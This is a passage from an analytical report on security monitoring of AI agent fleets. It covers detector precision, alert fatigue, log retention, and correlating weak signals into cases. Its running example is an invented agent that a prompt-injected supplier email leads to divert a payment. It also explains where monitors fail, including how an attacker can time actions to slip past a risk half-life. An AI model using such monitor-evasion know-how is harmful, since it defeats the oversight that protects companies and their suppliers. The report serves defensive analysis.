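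The trust score would rank the two agents the other way round, because it subtracts points for every event without a logarithm. One leak and one tool attempt would reduce it from 50 to 37, while ten tool attempts in quick succession would reduce it to 20. A company that used both scores could therefore get opposite answers about which agent to check first.

KYA also has a faster check, which compares the number of bad events in a minute with the per-minute average for the previous hour. It needs so little history that it can work on an agent that exists for only an afternoon, but it is too sensitive when bad events are rare. If an agent had one refusal in the past hour, a second refusal in the next minute would be 60 times the average rate, so the company would need to set a minimum count to avoid an alert.

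The diverted payment might not raise the runtime score. The agent used approved tools on its own company's data, so KYA would count an event only if a filter recognised the instructions in the supplier's email or a policy check blocked the edit.

Even a serious violation may not change an agent's place in the queue. KYA adds the agent's runtime score to the score for its settings and caps the total at 100. The accounts-payable agent already scores 100 on its settings, so misbehaviour can't raise its total. The 500 meeting-notes agents at 97.5 can rise by at most 2.5 points, however many forbidden attempts they make. To find the ones that have misbehaved, an analyst would have to sort them by runtime score alone.

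## Why more telemetry can hide real problems

After missing a fraud, a company is likely to collect more logs and buy another detector. Both can help, but they can also hide the next fraud among false alarms, because almost everything agents do is harmless and every detector makes some mistakes.

### A million tool calls a day

Suppose the invented company's 2,000 agents each make 500 tool calls a day, for a total of one million, and 10 of those calls are harmful. The company buys a detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it classifies 99.9% of all calls correctly.

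But 0.1% of 999,990 harmless calls is about 1,000 false alerts a day, fifty times the company's alert budget. Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, so precision is 0.9%. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 252 hours. If analysts open 20 at random each day, they will find a real problem about once every six days. The detector flags 90% of the harmful calls, but the analysts see less than 2% of them.

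The general formula is:

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all calls that are harmful, here 0.001%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless calls that the detector flags. Because the base rate is small, better recall barely improves precision. Catching all 10 harmful calls instead of 9 would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 1.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only 9 harmless calls a day, or about 1 in 111,000. To stay within the budget of 20 alerts a day, it could flag no more than 1 in 50,000 calls overall.

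This argument is older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produced a million audit records a day, with two daily intrusions affecting about 10 records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but with 70% recall, 58% would be real. Axelsson also expected audit data to grow faster than intrusions, which would make the problem worse.

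The same thing happens if the company starts running detectors on every prompt and file read as well as every tool call. With five million events a day and the same false positive rate, it gets 5,000 false alerts alongside the same 10 harmful actions. New data helps if it makes the detector more accurate, as the age of a supplier's bank account does, but collecting more events of the same kind only adds false alerts.

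A false positive rate also means little unless the seller says whether it applies to tool calls or to tasks. If the company's agents make 1 million tool calls a day and an average task takes 20 calls, they carry out 50,000 tasks a day. A 0.1% rate would then produce 1,000 false alerts a day if it applies to calls, but only 50 if it applies to tasks.

### What tests of agent monitors show

Tests on agents show the same effect, though most of them look for failed tasks rather than attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests detectors on simulated customer-service agents that gave up without reporting an error. One detector had a precision of about 98%, but the agents ran on a small, older model and failed in 144 of 165 runs. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that even if the detector worked just as well, its precision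 would drop to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

Other monitors show how much recall can drop when the false positive rate is kept low. On software tasks, a monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) raised no false alarms at its strictest setting but caught only 11.3% of failures. A looser setting caught 85.2% with 86.4% precision, though precision would also fall if failures were rarer. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a much worse result: monitors that checked recorded runs against formal rules caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At 50,000 tasks a day, that would mean more than 14,000 false alerts.

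A company could start from its alert budget instead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold that catches the most real problems without exceeding a fixed false positive rate. It warns against choosing monitors by AUROC, a common summary of accuracy, because AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. It also notes that a limit for the whole fleet doesn't cap the false positive rate in each group of agents. For example, the company's 500 meeting-notes agents could produce all 20 allowed false positives.

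A limit on false alarms can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its thresholds to allow false alarms on 10% of successful tasks, and in 25 of 48 experimental runs the monitor then raised no alerts. So many successful tasks had reached its highest risk level that alerting at that level would have exceeded the limit. An analyst looking at an empty queue couldn't tell whether the agents were behaving well or the monitor had stopped raising alerts. On the benchmark where it worked best, the monitor caught 83.7% of failures with a false positive rate of 8.8%.

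### Adding a second and a third detector

Suppose the company adds detectors as good as the first and opens an alert whenever any of them flags a call. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the results look like this.

| Detectors | Harmful calls flagged per day | False alerts per day | Precision | How often 20 random checks a day find a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | Every 6 days |
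| 2 | 9.9 | 2,000 | 0.5% | Every 10 days |
| 3 | 9.99 | 3,000 | 0.3% | Every 15 days |

The second detector catches about one more harmful call a day, and the third adds one about every 11 days. Each also produces roughly 1,000 more false alerts. Recall rises to almost 100%, but analysts find fewer real problems unless they have a good way to decide which alerts to open first.

Overlap between the detectors changes these numbers. Two detectors that flag exactly the same calls are no better or worse than one. The worst case is a pair that misses the same harmful call but wrongly flags different harmless ones, because the second detector then adds 1,000 false alerts and catches nothing new. This could easily happen if neither detector can read the finance system's log.

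The company could instead open an alert only when two detectors agree. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 8.1 harmful calls and one harmless call a day, for a precision of 89%. That looks like a solution, but the result depends heavily on independence. If just 10% of the first detector's false alerts also set off the second, there will be 100 false alerts a day and precision will be 7.5%. Some overlap is likely, because a harmless event that looks odd in one way often looks odd in others. The accounts-payable agent's busy quarter-end, for example, could set off detectors for payments, sign-ins and token use all at once. (Joining related events into one case runs into the same difficulty.)

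Naagarajan and Streif tested two detectors of agent failures, and their results are a rare measurement of how much such detectors overlap. One detector reads the model's internal activity, and the other compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs. Of the 144 failures, both caught 62, only the first caught 18, and only the second caught 28. Together they caught 108, fewer than the roughly 120 expected if they had missed failures independently. The test had only 21 successful runs, too few to measure how much the false alarms overlapped.

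Adding signals doesn't always help, even when the false positive rate stays fixed. Naagarajan and Streif also combined those two signals and a check for tool errors into one score. When 10% of successful runs were allowed to raise a false alarm, the combined score caught 63.2% of failures and the text detector alone caught 62.5%. The combined score was clearly better at 5%, but worse at 20%.

### What analysts face

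Most evidence about the people who read alerts comes from ordinary security monitoring. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms an intrusion analyst could tolerate, so he used research on power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. Senior managers helped to recruit the participants, and most of the centres were in the UK, so the study is more useful for understanding the problem than for estimating how common it is.

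Its main finding is that analysts separate detector errors from what they call benign triggers, in which a rule works correctly but the activity is legitimate. For example, an alert from the rule against payments to a bank account changed within the past day is a benign trigger if the supplier really has moved to a new bank. It is a detector error if the rule mixes up days and months and reads a change on 10 March as one on 3 October. Both are false positives, but they need different remedies. An engineer can correct the date error, but making the detector more accurate won't remove the benign trigger. That requires information from outside the log, such as a note that someone phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

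Some cases are harder to classify. One interviewee described a customer that set off a database attack alarm whenever it sold a certain folding table, because the order contained the words "drop table". The rule matched the words it was meant to match, but the order contained no database command.

Agents also trigger benign alerts. Datadog uses some agents to judge stored conversations, which may contain text telling a model to ignore its instructions. A prompt-injection detector would correctly flag that text, but the judging agent can't call tools or act for a user. Levine and colleagues therefore evaluate such agents separately from customer-facing ones.

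The best measurement of alert volume comes from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and, for the last 20 months of that period, worked out why the alerts had fired.

| Reason | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
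| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

During those months the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day. Software handled 45% of them, leaving almost 14,000 for a team of nine. At one minute each, those would take about 229 hours a day. Much of the noise came from security work itself. As many as three-quarters of the benign triggers were tests by outside security firms working with the centre or notices that logging had failed. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking system.

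The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts from only three attacks, and one compromised database server produced 1,101 of them. Some of the unknown alerts may be attacks that nobody recognised. The centre runs an unusually open research network, and the data covers only network alerts, so companies could see quite different shares.

The attack on the database server shows that many alerts don't guarantee a quick response. The attacker got in at 3:42 one morning and the first alert fired two minutes later, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until 7:11. Fewer people work at night, so tiredness may not have caused the delay. Despite their number, network alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users or other parties found those four.

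Analysts can misjudge even the alerts they review. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees alarms from their own security centre. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. If analysts were 83% accurate on both real and harmless alerts, and had time to review all 1,009 of the invented company's daily alerts, they would dismiss one or two of the 9 real ones and escalate about 170 harmless ones. Twelve people are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the calculation shows why human review doesn't remove the base-rate problem.

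It is much less clear how far a heavy workload itself reduces accuracy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications, 87 of them core studies. It proposes measuring alert fatigue by the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. For that fall, it mainly cites what analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues and what practitioners report. It finds that few of the core studies tested their methods in working security centres.

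Industry surveys add little evidence that more telemetry hides real problems. In a 2022 survey reported by Security Magazine, companies with at least ten cloud security tools were 67% more likely to get over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. This is consistent with more tools producing more alerts, but larger companies probably have both more tools and more activity. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey in which security staff blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. Vectra, which ran the survey, sells threat detection, so it benefits if customers are unhappy with their current tools.

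Alert fatigue is therefore a well-documented complaint, but few studies have measured its effect on accuracy, and none of these human studies tested analysts on alerts about AI agents. Even without fatigue, the invented company's analysts would have time to check only about 20 of the 1,009 alerts. Automated triage could check them all, but it makes mistakes too. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that five common ways of using a language model for triage each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts, although their own design missed 3.1%.

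### Collecting data without alerting on it

A company can avoid many false alerts without discarding evidence, because it doesn't have to raise alerts on everything it stores. In an interview with SC Media (2026), Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at the AI company Cerebras, gives the usual reason for logging broadly, which is that after something goes wrong, investigators need enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. He says the hard part is making sense of all that data.

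Levine and colleagues found that an application's log could show an agent's last call but omit the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. If the company had kept the mail log, it could find the email behind the diverted payment and search for other agents that received the same email.

Reducing alerts by discarding detail can damage an investigation. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring software summarised each scan of many machines in a single alert and left out the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the targets of only about half of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from the connection logs, which raised the number of known target addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre keeps those logs for only two years because of their size, so this wouldn't have worked for an older attack.

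Stored data can also reduce future noise. Before switching on a new rule, the company can run it on last month's records and count how often it would have fired. If it would have fired 300 times a day, an engineer can narrow the rule before any analyst sees its alerts.

For the accounts-payable agent, the company might divide its records like this.

| Record | Store it? | Raise an alert? |
|---|---|---|
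| Payment to an account changed within the past day | Yes | Yes |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | Yes | Only with other evidence |
| Sudden rise in token use | Yes | Only with a policy violation or risky action |
| Supplier's email and the agent's full prompt | Yes, for a limited time and with restricted access | No |
| Repeated copies of the same conversation | No | No |

The third row follows Datadog's practice. Levine and colleagues treat unusual behaviour as a lead to investigate, and advise against security alerts based only on rising costs or token use. They found that matches on email addresses often reflected routine work. One of their rules therefore checks a tool's output for credentials and certain personal data, and fires only if the same session contains a prompt flagged for attempted data theft.

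But a stored record can't stop anything by itself. If the company only stores changes to bank details and has no rule for the payment that follows, it may not learn about the fraud until the real supplier asks for its money. So the few events that need a quick response should raise alerts, even if some of the alerts are false.

### How much data agents leave behind

Agent logs can be large, and their size varies widely. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) measured 433 conversations with a coding agent. The median took up 380 KB, and 5% took up more than 1.4 MB. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) examined a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. Its median task left 715 KB on disk, but one task in ten left at least 81 MB. According to the operator, the system had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, or about 56 MB per round.

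If each of the invented company's 50,000 daily tasks left 380 KB, it would store 19 GB a day, or about 7 TB a year. At 56 MB each, it would store 2.8 TB a day, or about a petabyte a year. A budget based on the median task could therefore be far too low. These figures cover files that the agents' software saved, including working copies and debugging records, so they don't measure how much a company would send to its SIEM.

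Much of this volume adds nothing to an investigation. Yu and colleagues tested eight agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) with the same model and the same questions about a set of files. LangGraph kept 5.10 MB per task and OpenAI's framework kept 0.33 MB, yet both kept enough to rebuild the complete conversation history. CrewAI kept 0.32 MB but didn't separate the individual calls, so an investigator couldn't rebuild the history from its files. LangGraph saved the whole history again at every step, and the average piece of content appeared almost 13 times. Storing each block of data only once made the files 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller and just as useful for rebuilding the history.

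Prompts are growing as well. Levine and colleagues report that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer. In the traces Datadog analysed, 69% of input tokens were in system prompts, which are often the same across requests. A company could store each version of a system prompt once and record only the version number with each request.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. By default, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of each session with the user's messages and the details of every tool call, according to *TraceLab* (2026). The logs also include the model's reasoning, but it is encrypted, so the employer keeps everything its employees typed but can't read why the agent acted. Datadog's own traces contained email addresses and other personal data. The accounts-payable agent's logs would also contain suppliers' bank details,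 which would make the log store a target for thieves.

Yu and colleagues worry more about the duties that come with keeping data than about the price of storage. Their method of storing each block once makes deletion harder, because several records may share a block and someone has to check them all first. The company might keep the accounts-payable agent's tool calls and payment references for years but delete the full text of suppliers' emails after 90 days. That would limit the damage from a leak, but if a supplier noticed a missing payment after four months, the email that caused it would be gone.

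## Joining separate events into one case

Storing records without raising alerts keeps the queue short, but it may also mean that nobody looks at any of the records of an attack. The company had three findings about the accounts-payable agent before the agent sent a payment to the attacker, each minor on its own.

| Finding | Why an analyst might ignore it |
|---|---|
| The agent can edit suppliers' bank details, although its job is to submit payments | Many agents have permissions they don't need, and this one had caused no trouble |
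| At 09:02 the agent opens a supplier's email from an unfamiliar address | Suppliers hire new staff, and the company gets about ten such emails a day |
| At 09:04 the agent changes that supplier's bank account | Suppliers move to new banks, and the company's agents make about five such changes a day |

Together, the three findings look like a common kind of fraud. A rule against payments to newly changed accounts would fire only when the agent submits the payment at 09:15. Software that joined them at 09:04 would give eleven minutes' warning. That isn't enough time for an analyst's usual fifteen-minute check, but it is enough to put the payment on hold.

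### Linking the findings

Each of the three findings appears under a different name: the agent's own name in the inventory, "ap-agent" in the mail log and "svc-finance-02" in the finance log. If the inventory lists both accounts, or a trace identifier connects the two events, software can assign all three findings to the agent.

Closeness in time is weaker evidence that events are related. If the software paired every bank-detail change with any unfamiliar email from the previous ten minutes, ten such emails and five changes spread over an eight-hour day would produce about one unrelated pair a day. If both events also had to concern the same supplier, a company with 300 suppliers would see a chance pair less than once a year. The real number would be higher, because a supplier with new owners may well write from a new address to announce a new bank account.

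An entity graph lets software look for all of these links at once. Each point is a user, agent, account, tool or piece of data, and each line records how two points are related. Here the email connects to the mailbox account, which connects to the agent. The agent connects to its bank-detail editor and its service account, and the service account connects to the supplier's record. The email also names the supplier, which connects it to the change by a second route. An analyst can start from any of the three findings and reach the other two in a few steps.

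### What Zenity puts in an Issue

The agent-security company Zenity sells a feature of this kind called Issues. According to its documentation, an Issue combines configuration weaknesses, events from agents' runs, and relationships between resources. Some Issues are incidents, in which several signals indicate a threat. Others are exposures, in which the configuration leaves a path open to an attacker. Zenity uses different rules to close each kind.

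Each Issue has a plain-language account of what happened, who was involved and what data was at risk. A timeline lists events such as the message that started a session, prompt injection attempts, and calls to tools like Outlook or Salesforce. A graph of possible attack paths shows how agents, users, data sources and outside systems are connected. A table of the original findings lets the analyst check the account against the evidence, which matters because AI writes some of the Issues.

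Zenity labels findings Build Time if they come from an agent's configuration and Run Time if they come from its behaviour. For the accounts-payable agent, the excessive permission would be Build Time, and the email and the bank-detail change would be Run Time. An Issue that joined them would have both labels. That combination deserves attention because it suggests someone may already be exploiting the weakness.

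Zenity's examples of lines in the graph include "used by", "owned by", "viewable by" and "editable by". An "editable by" line shows that a user could change an agent, which helps in estimating the blast radius, but it doesn't show that the user ever did.

Zenity initially rates each Issue from Low to Critical based on the risk factors of its findings. According to a Zenity blog post, the severity rises automatically when exploitation begins. The documentation includes neither a formula for severity nor the rule for grouping findings. A buyer therefore can't tell in advance whether the three findings about the accounts-payable agent would become one Issue, or how severe it would be.

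Zenity says in its launch release that the new features "help organizations reduce noise", and in its blog post that "the queue shrinks". The post gives no before-and-after alert counts, precision or recall. In March, Zenity (2026) announced a broader release that joins configuration, behaviour and other signals into what it calls unified risk objects. Help Net Security's *Zenity advances context-aware security for AI agents* describes that release, also without measurements. No independent test of Issues appears to be public.

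Even a shorter queue would be weak evidence, because grouping 60 harmless alerts into 10 harmless Issues would shorten it without finding any attacks. Precision would be more informative, and Zenity may already have some of the data to measure it, because it asks users whether the risk in each Issue was accurate.

### Adding up weak signals

Once software has linked several findings, it needs a rule for deciding when they add up to an alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tests one such rule in a preprint dated November. Each entity, such as a user, device or service, has a risk r between 0 and 1. Each new signal has a weight w, also between 0 and 1, and raises the risk like this:

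r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The r on the right is the risk before the signal, and the r on the left is the risk after it. A signal with a weight of 0.5 closes half of the remaining gap to 1. The first such signal takes an entity from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. The risk can grow with every signal but never exceed 1. The weights are not true, independent probabilities, so r cannot be read as the chance that at least one of the signals points to a real attack. Canale warns that the scores only rank alerts.

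An entity triggers an alert when its risk reaches 0.7 and either at least two different signals contributed or one signal had a weight of at least 0.5. Two signals of 0.5 in quick succession pass this test. The entity then triggers no further alerts for six hours. If the accounts-payable agent triggered an alert at 09:04, its payment at 09:15 wouldn't trigger another, so the first alert has to prompt someone to act.

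Each signal's risk also decays, with a half-life of six hours. If the two signals arrive six hours apart, the first has fallen to 0.25 by the time the second arrives. The total is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625, which is below the 0.7 needed for an alert. Two signals of 0.5 trigger an alert only if they arrive within about two hours of each other, so an attacker who knows the half-life can avoid one by waiting longer between actions.

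The weight depends on how often a rule fires:

w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)

Here s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A signal keeps half its score if its rule fires ten times a day, and a tenth if the rule fires 90 times a day.

A posture finding, such as the accounts-payable agent's excessive permission, is a lasting condition rather than an event. If the software scored it as an event, its risk would fade to almost nothing within two days, even though the agent still had the permission. The company could instead give the finding a fixed weight that lasts until someone removes the permission. The invented scores below show how the case would build up.

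| Finding | Score | Times a day | Weight | Agent's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to edit bank details | – | – | 0.30 (fixed) | 0.30 |
| Email from an unfamiliar address | 0.8 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Change of bank account | 0.6 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

No single finding comes close to 0.7. The email and the change alone would reach only 0.64, so the combined score reaches 0.7 only with the permission. The permission would also bring the agent closer to an alert every time a real supplier changed banks, which is another reason to remove it.

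The discount for frequent rules also weakens a signal when harmless events of the same kind become common. In one of Canale's tests, attackers ran malicious programs that no one in the company had used before. The method found 70% of these attacks, but only 5% once employees were also installing 300 new harmless programs a day. Companies that are still adopting agents could have the same problem. If a company has 60 first uses of new agent tools a day, each one, including an attacker's, keeps only a seventh of its score.

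### Canale's simulated company

Canale tested the rule in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, and its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale wrote 26 types of attack. In one, an account signs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. In another, a service reads whole tables of user data. The simulation also includes harmless events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to real emergencies.

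Canale mainly judges each method by the share of attacks it finds before exceeding 10 false positives a day, half the invented company's alert budget. How a method combines signals makes a large difference.

| Method | Attacks found within 10 false positives a day |
|---|---|
| Adding the weights together | 2% |
| The rule above, with a milder discount for frequent signals | 10% |
| The rule above, with the discount s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10) | 49% |

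At their normal alert thresholds, the last two methods both found 62% of attacks, but the stronger discount reduced false positives from 290 a day to 30. Results worsened when Canale raised the half-life from 1 hour to 24. False positives rose from about 10 a day to 120 because harmless signals accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale concludes that slow attacks need a separate detector.

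These methods add up the signals for each entity separately, although the software uses lists such as the device inventory to assign a laptop's signals to its owner. In Canale's graph method, a signal on one entity also adds 40% of its weight to every entity directly linked to it. The graph links entities that appear in the same events, so a link does not show that one caused the other.

Because of the 40% share, it matters which accounts are recorded as belonging to the same agent. Suppose the mailbox account and the service account each receive a signal of 0.5. If the software records both as belonging to the accounts-payable agent, the agent's risk is 0.75. If it records them only as linked, each account has 0.5 from its own signal and 0.2 from the other's, which combine to 0.6, so neither account triggers an alert.

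Canale tested how much the spreading contributes by switching it off while keeping the attacks and signals the same. The comparison uses ten simulated periods, rules adjusted to ignore known harmless activity, and a limit of 10 false positives a day. A layer here is a part of the company's systems, such as employees' laptops or the servers that run its services.

| Attacks | Cases | Found without spreading | Found with spreading |
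|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in two or more layers | 121 | 62% | 81% |
| Evidence in one layer | 238 | 63% | 66% |

Spreading risk therefore found about 23 more of the 121 attacks that crossed layers. It helped much less with the others, which makes sense because an attack that leaves all its evidence in one place needs less joining. The diverted payment left evidence in the mail system, an outside service and the finance system, so it looks more like the attacks that crossed layers.

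Spreading risk raises alerts on several of the identities that an attack touches, but doesn't combine them into one case for one analyst. Canale counts dossiers, each holding all the alerts on one entity within 24 hours. The graph method opened an average of 4.3 dossiers per attack it found, compared with 2.2 without the graph. Canale suggests merging alerts on connected entities into one incident, but didn't build this. A company that tried it would have to leave out widely shared systems. Nearly every agent in finance connects to the finance system, for example, so their alerts would otherwise all end up in one case.

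Widely shared entities also cause trouble when risk spreads, so Canale stops any entity with more than 150 neighbours from passing risk on. In a test of an earlier version of the graph method, lowering this limit from 150 to 50 cut false positives from 633 a day to 368 but reduced recall from 76% to 70%. The limit could be a problem for AI agents. If the accounts-payable agent is linked to the records of 300 suppliers, it exceeds the limit, so signals about the agent wouldn't reach its service account.

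### Growth, missing links and real logs

Canale also multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten while keeping the budget at 10 false positives a day. Recall fell from 62% to 32% because each attack had to rank above ten times as many harmless events to get near the top of the list. The computing needed per event hardly changed, and false positives at the normal threshold rose only from 31 to 34 a day for the rule with the stronger discount. The recall figures are for a version that doesn't use the graph, so it is unclear how much the graph would help. If the invented company grew from 2,000 agents to 20,000 with the same analysts, it would probably miss more attacks, even if its software easily handled the extra traffic.

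Missing identity information raised false positives but had little effect on recall. Without the list of which device belongs to whom, false positives rose by 64%, from 31 a day to 51, because a person and their laptop became two entities that could each trigger an alert. When Canale deleted 30% of the identifiers that connect events across systems, such as user and device names, false positives rose from 31 a day to 38. Canale calls the identity lists "single points of failure", which is a stronger claim than these results support. However, the published figures again cover methods without the graph, and the graph probably depends more on correct links.

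The simulation also favours joining events in other ways. Every system keeps logs and every event carries the right identifiers unless a test deliberately removes some, so the positive results are best cases, as Canale acknowledges. The simulation also has far more attacks than a real company would, about 35 a day for 200 people. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after adjusting the rules, and the best graph method found only 30% of those attacks, compared with 97% for the other 16 types.

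Results on real logs were much weaker. Canale used 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had carried out attacks. None of the main methods found any of the 169 attack cases, even with 100 false positives a day allowed. Adding a neural network that learns which connections are normal produced one useful alert, which covered 19 of the cases.

Canale attributes this result to the laboratory's data, which comes from a single log source and has no identity lists, so there was little to join. The attackers' sign-ins also looked like millions of ordinary first-time sign-ins. Signals for such new connections appeared 32,000 times a day, and a rule that fires that often keeps only about 1/3,200 of its score. Both points are plausible, but many companies have the same problems. A company that collects only sign-in logs for its agents is unlikely to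 get results like those in the simulation.

Canale also tried the methods on detailed records from a single computer, which included three labelled attacks. Spreading risk over the graph found all three within minutes but produced 109 false positives a day. Within the budget of 10, no method found any of the attacks.

The study covers people, devices, services and ordinary programs rather than AI agents, and it uses language models only to triage the alerts. The accounts-payable agent resembles one of the simulated services in some ways, since it runs in the background and uses several systems. But a service tends to repeat the same connections, while an agent chooses its own steps and may form new connections every day, which would probably make its graph noisier. The study is good evidence that discounting frequent signals and linking systems can help under favourable conditions, but it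 gives no reliable estimate of how many hijacked agents a company would catch.

### When one agent works for another

Software also needs a way to assign risk when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the company adds a month-end agent that uses the accounts-payable agent to clear overdue invoices, and one of the payments goes to an attacker. The attacker may have hijacked the month-end agent and passed bad instructions through it, or may have emailed the accounts-payable agent directly.

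The open-source scorer KYA holds the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to sub-agents, responsible for what they do. When a sub-agent misbehaves, KYA attaches the orchestrator's name to the event and subtracts points from the orchestrator's trust score, which starts at 50.

| Sub-agent's misbehaviour | Points lost each time | Events until "risky" (below 40) | Events until "blocked" (below 15) |
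|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to use an unapproved tool | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Data leak | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Attempt to reach another customer's data | 15 | 1 | 3 |

Quadri designed this for attacks in which someone takes over an exposed sub-agent and uses it to influence an orchestrator that breaks no rules itself. Quadri cites research in which such attacks succeeded 40–78% of the time against undefended systems. If KYA penalized only the sub-agent, the orchestrator would keep a clean record while still acting on bad information.

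The number of events needed to reach each band follows directly from the points, as anyone can check by subtracting from 50, although Quadri presents it as the result of reproducing this attack on a bank's loan agents. These numbers show how quickly KYA would react after detecting the misbehaviour, but not how often it would detect it.

It is also unclear whether the sub-agent loses points. Quadri writes in one place that KYA deducts points only from the orchestrator, and in another that it deducts them from both. This matters when orchestrators share a sub-agent. Suppose ten orchestrators use the same hijacked invoice reader, and it makes 12 unapproved attempts for each of them. All ten orchestrators would drop to 14 points, in the "blocked" band, but the hijacked reader would still have 50 if KYA deducted points only from orchestrators.

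Narayanan and Nagaraj's method for banks, which blocks every agent that depends on one that has failed its safety tests, follows the flow of data instead of responsibility. It also calculates how badly each agent is affected:

Combined score = the agent's own score + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

"Upstream" covers every agent whose output reaches a given agent, directly or through others. In the simulated bank, the trade-execution agent fails, and the failure reaches a report formatter three steps away. The formatter has one failed agent and two blocked ones upstream, so its score rises from 4.8 to 29.8. Another affected agent, which sends warnings about breached limits, rises from 16.4 to 36.4, higher than the trade-execution agent's own score of 35.2.

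An analyst who sorted the agents by this score would therefore open a victim's record before finding the cause. Narayanan and Nagaraj sensibly don't use the score to decide which agents to block, partly because three blocked agents upstream would add as many points as one failed agent. The score is better for showing how far a failure has spread than for choosing where to start an investigation.

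Under their definition, an agent that calls another as a tool depends on it, so a failed test of the accounts-payable agent would block the month-end agent. To cover bad instructions as well, the map needs a link in the opposite direction, which creates a loop. The method doesn't allow loops, so Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each round of an exchange as a separate copy of the agent, up to a fixed number of rounds.

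A company could combine the two ideas by recording, for each harmful event, which agent acted, which agent asked it to, and which agents used the result. It should usually start by restricting the agent that acted, because that agent has the credentials. An analyst can then read the instruction the month-end agent gave. If it asked only for overdue invoices to be cleared, and the new bank details came from an email, the month-end agent did nothing wrong and shouldn't lose points. Agents that used the result need checking only if they used it after the hijacking began.

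### How a wrong link blames the wrong agent

All of these methods can attribute events to the wrong agent if a link is wrong or too vague. The accounts-payable agent shares the service account "svc-finance-02" with two other programs. Suppose the bank-detail change has a weight of 0.4 and the payment to the new account, which is much rarer, has a weight of 0.8. The finance log records both events under the service account, so the software has to decide which of the three programs to attribute them to.

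| How the software assigns the signals | Accounts-payable agent's risk | Risk of each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| In full to every program that uses the account | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 40% to every program that uses the account | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| In full to the program identified by the trace | 0.88 | 0 |

The first method triggers three alerts, two of them about innocent programs. The second avoids those false alerts but also misses the hijacked agent. Only the trace distinguishes the hijacked agent from the innocent programs. In Canale's simulation, giving neighbours 20%, 40% or 60% of a signal's weight made little difference, but the links there were correct. When programs share an account, changing the percentage can't make up for not knowing which program acted.

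An error in the recorded links can do more damage when the links decide which agents have to stop. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's bank example, an agent that standardises market data relies on the credit-decision agent, and both keep running when the trade-execution agent fails. If someone had wrongly recorded that the market-data agent relied on trade execution, the method would have blocked the market-data agent and a data-retrieval agent that depends on it, even though both would have passed their own tests. A missing link instead lets an agent that receives bad data keep running.

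Outdated links between accounts and agents cause similar errors. Suppose finance IT gives the accounts-payable agent its own account in June, but the inventory still lists the agent under its old service account, "svc-finance-02". In July, an attacker misuses the old account. The software adds the risk to the accounts-payable agent, and someone may stop payments to suppliers while the attacker carries on.

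To limit this damage, the software could store the source and date of each link. A trace that shows one agent calling another is strong evidence, but an inventory entry may be out of date, and two events linked only by timing may be unrelated. The company could let weak links group findings into one case for an analyst to read, but require a trace or another direct record before a link can add to an agent's score or stop the agent from working.

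## Choosing which findings reach a person, and what happens next

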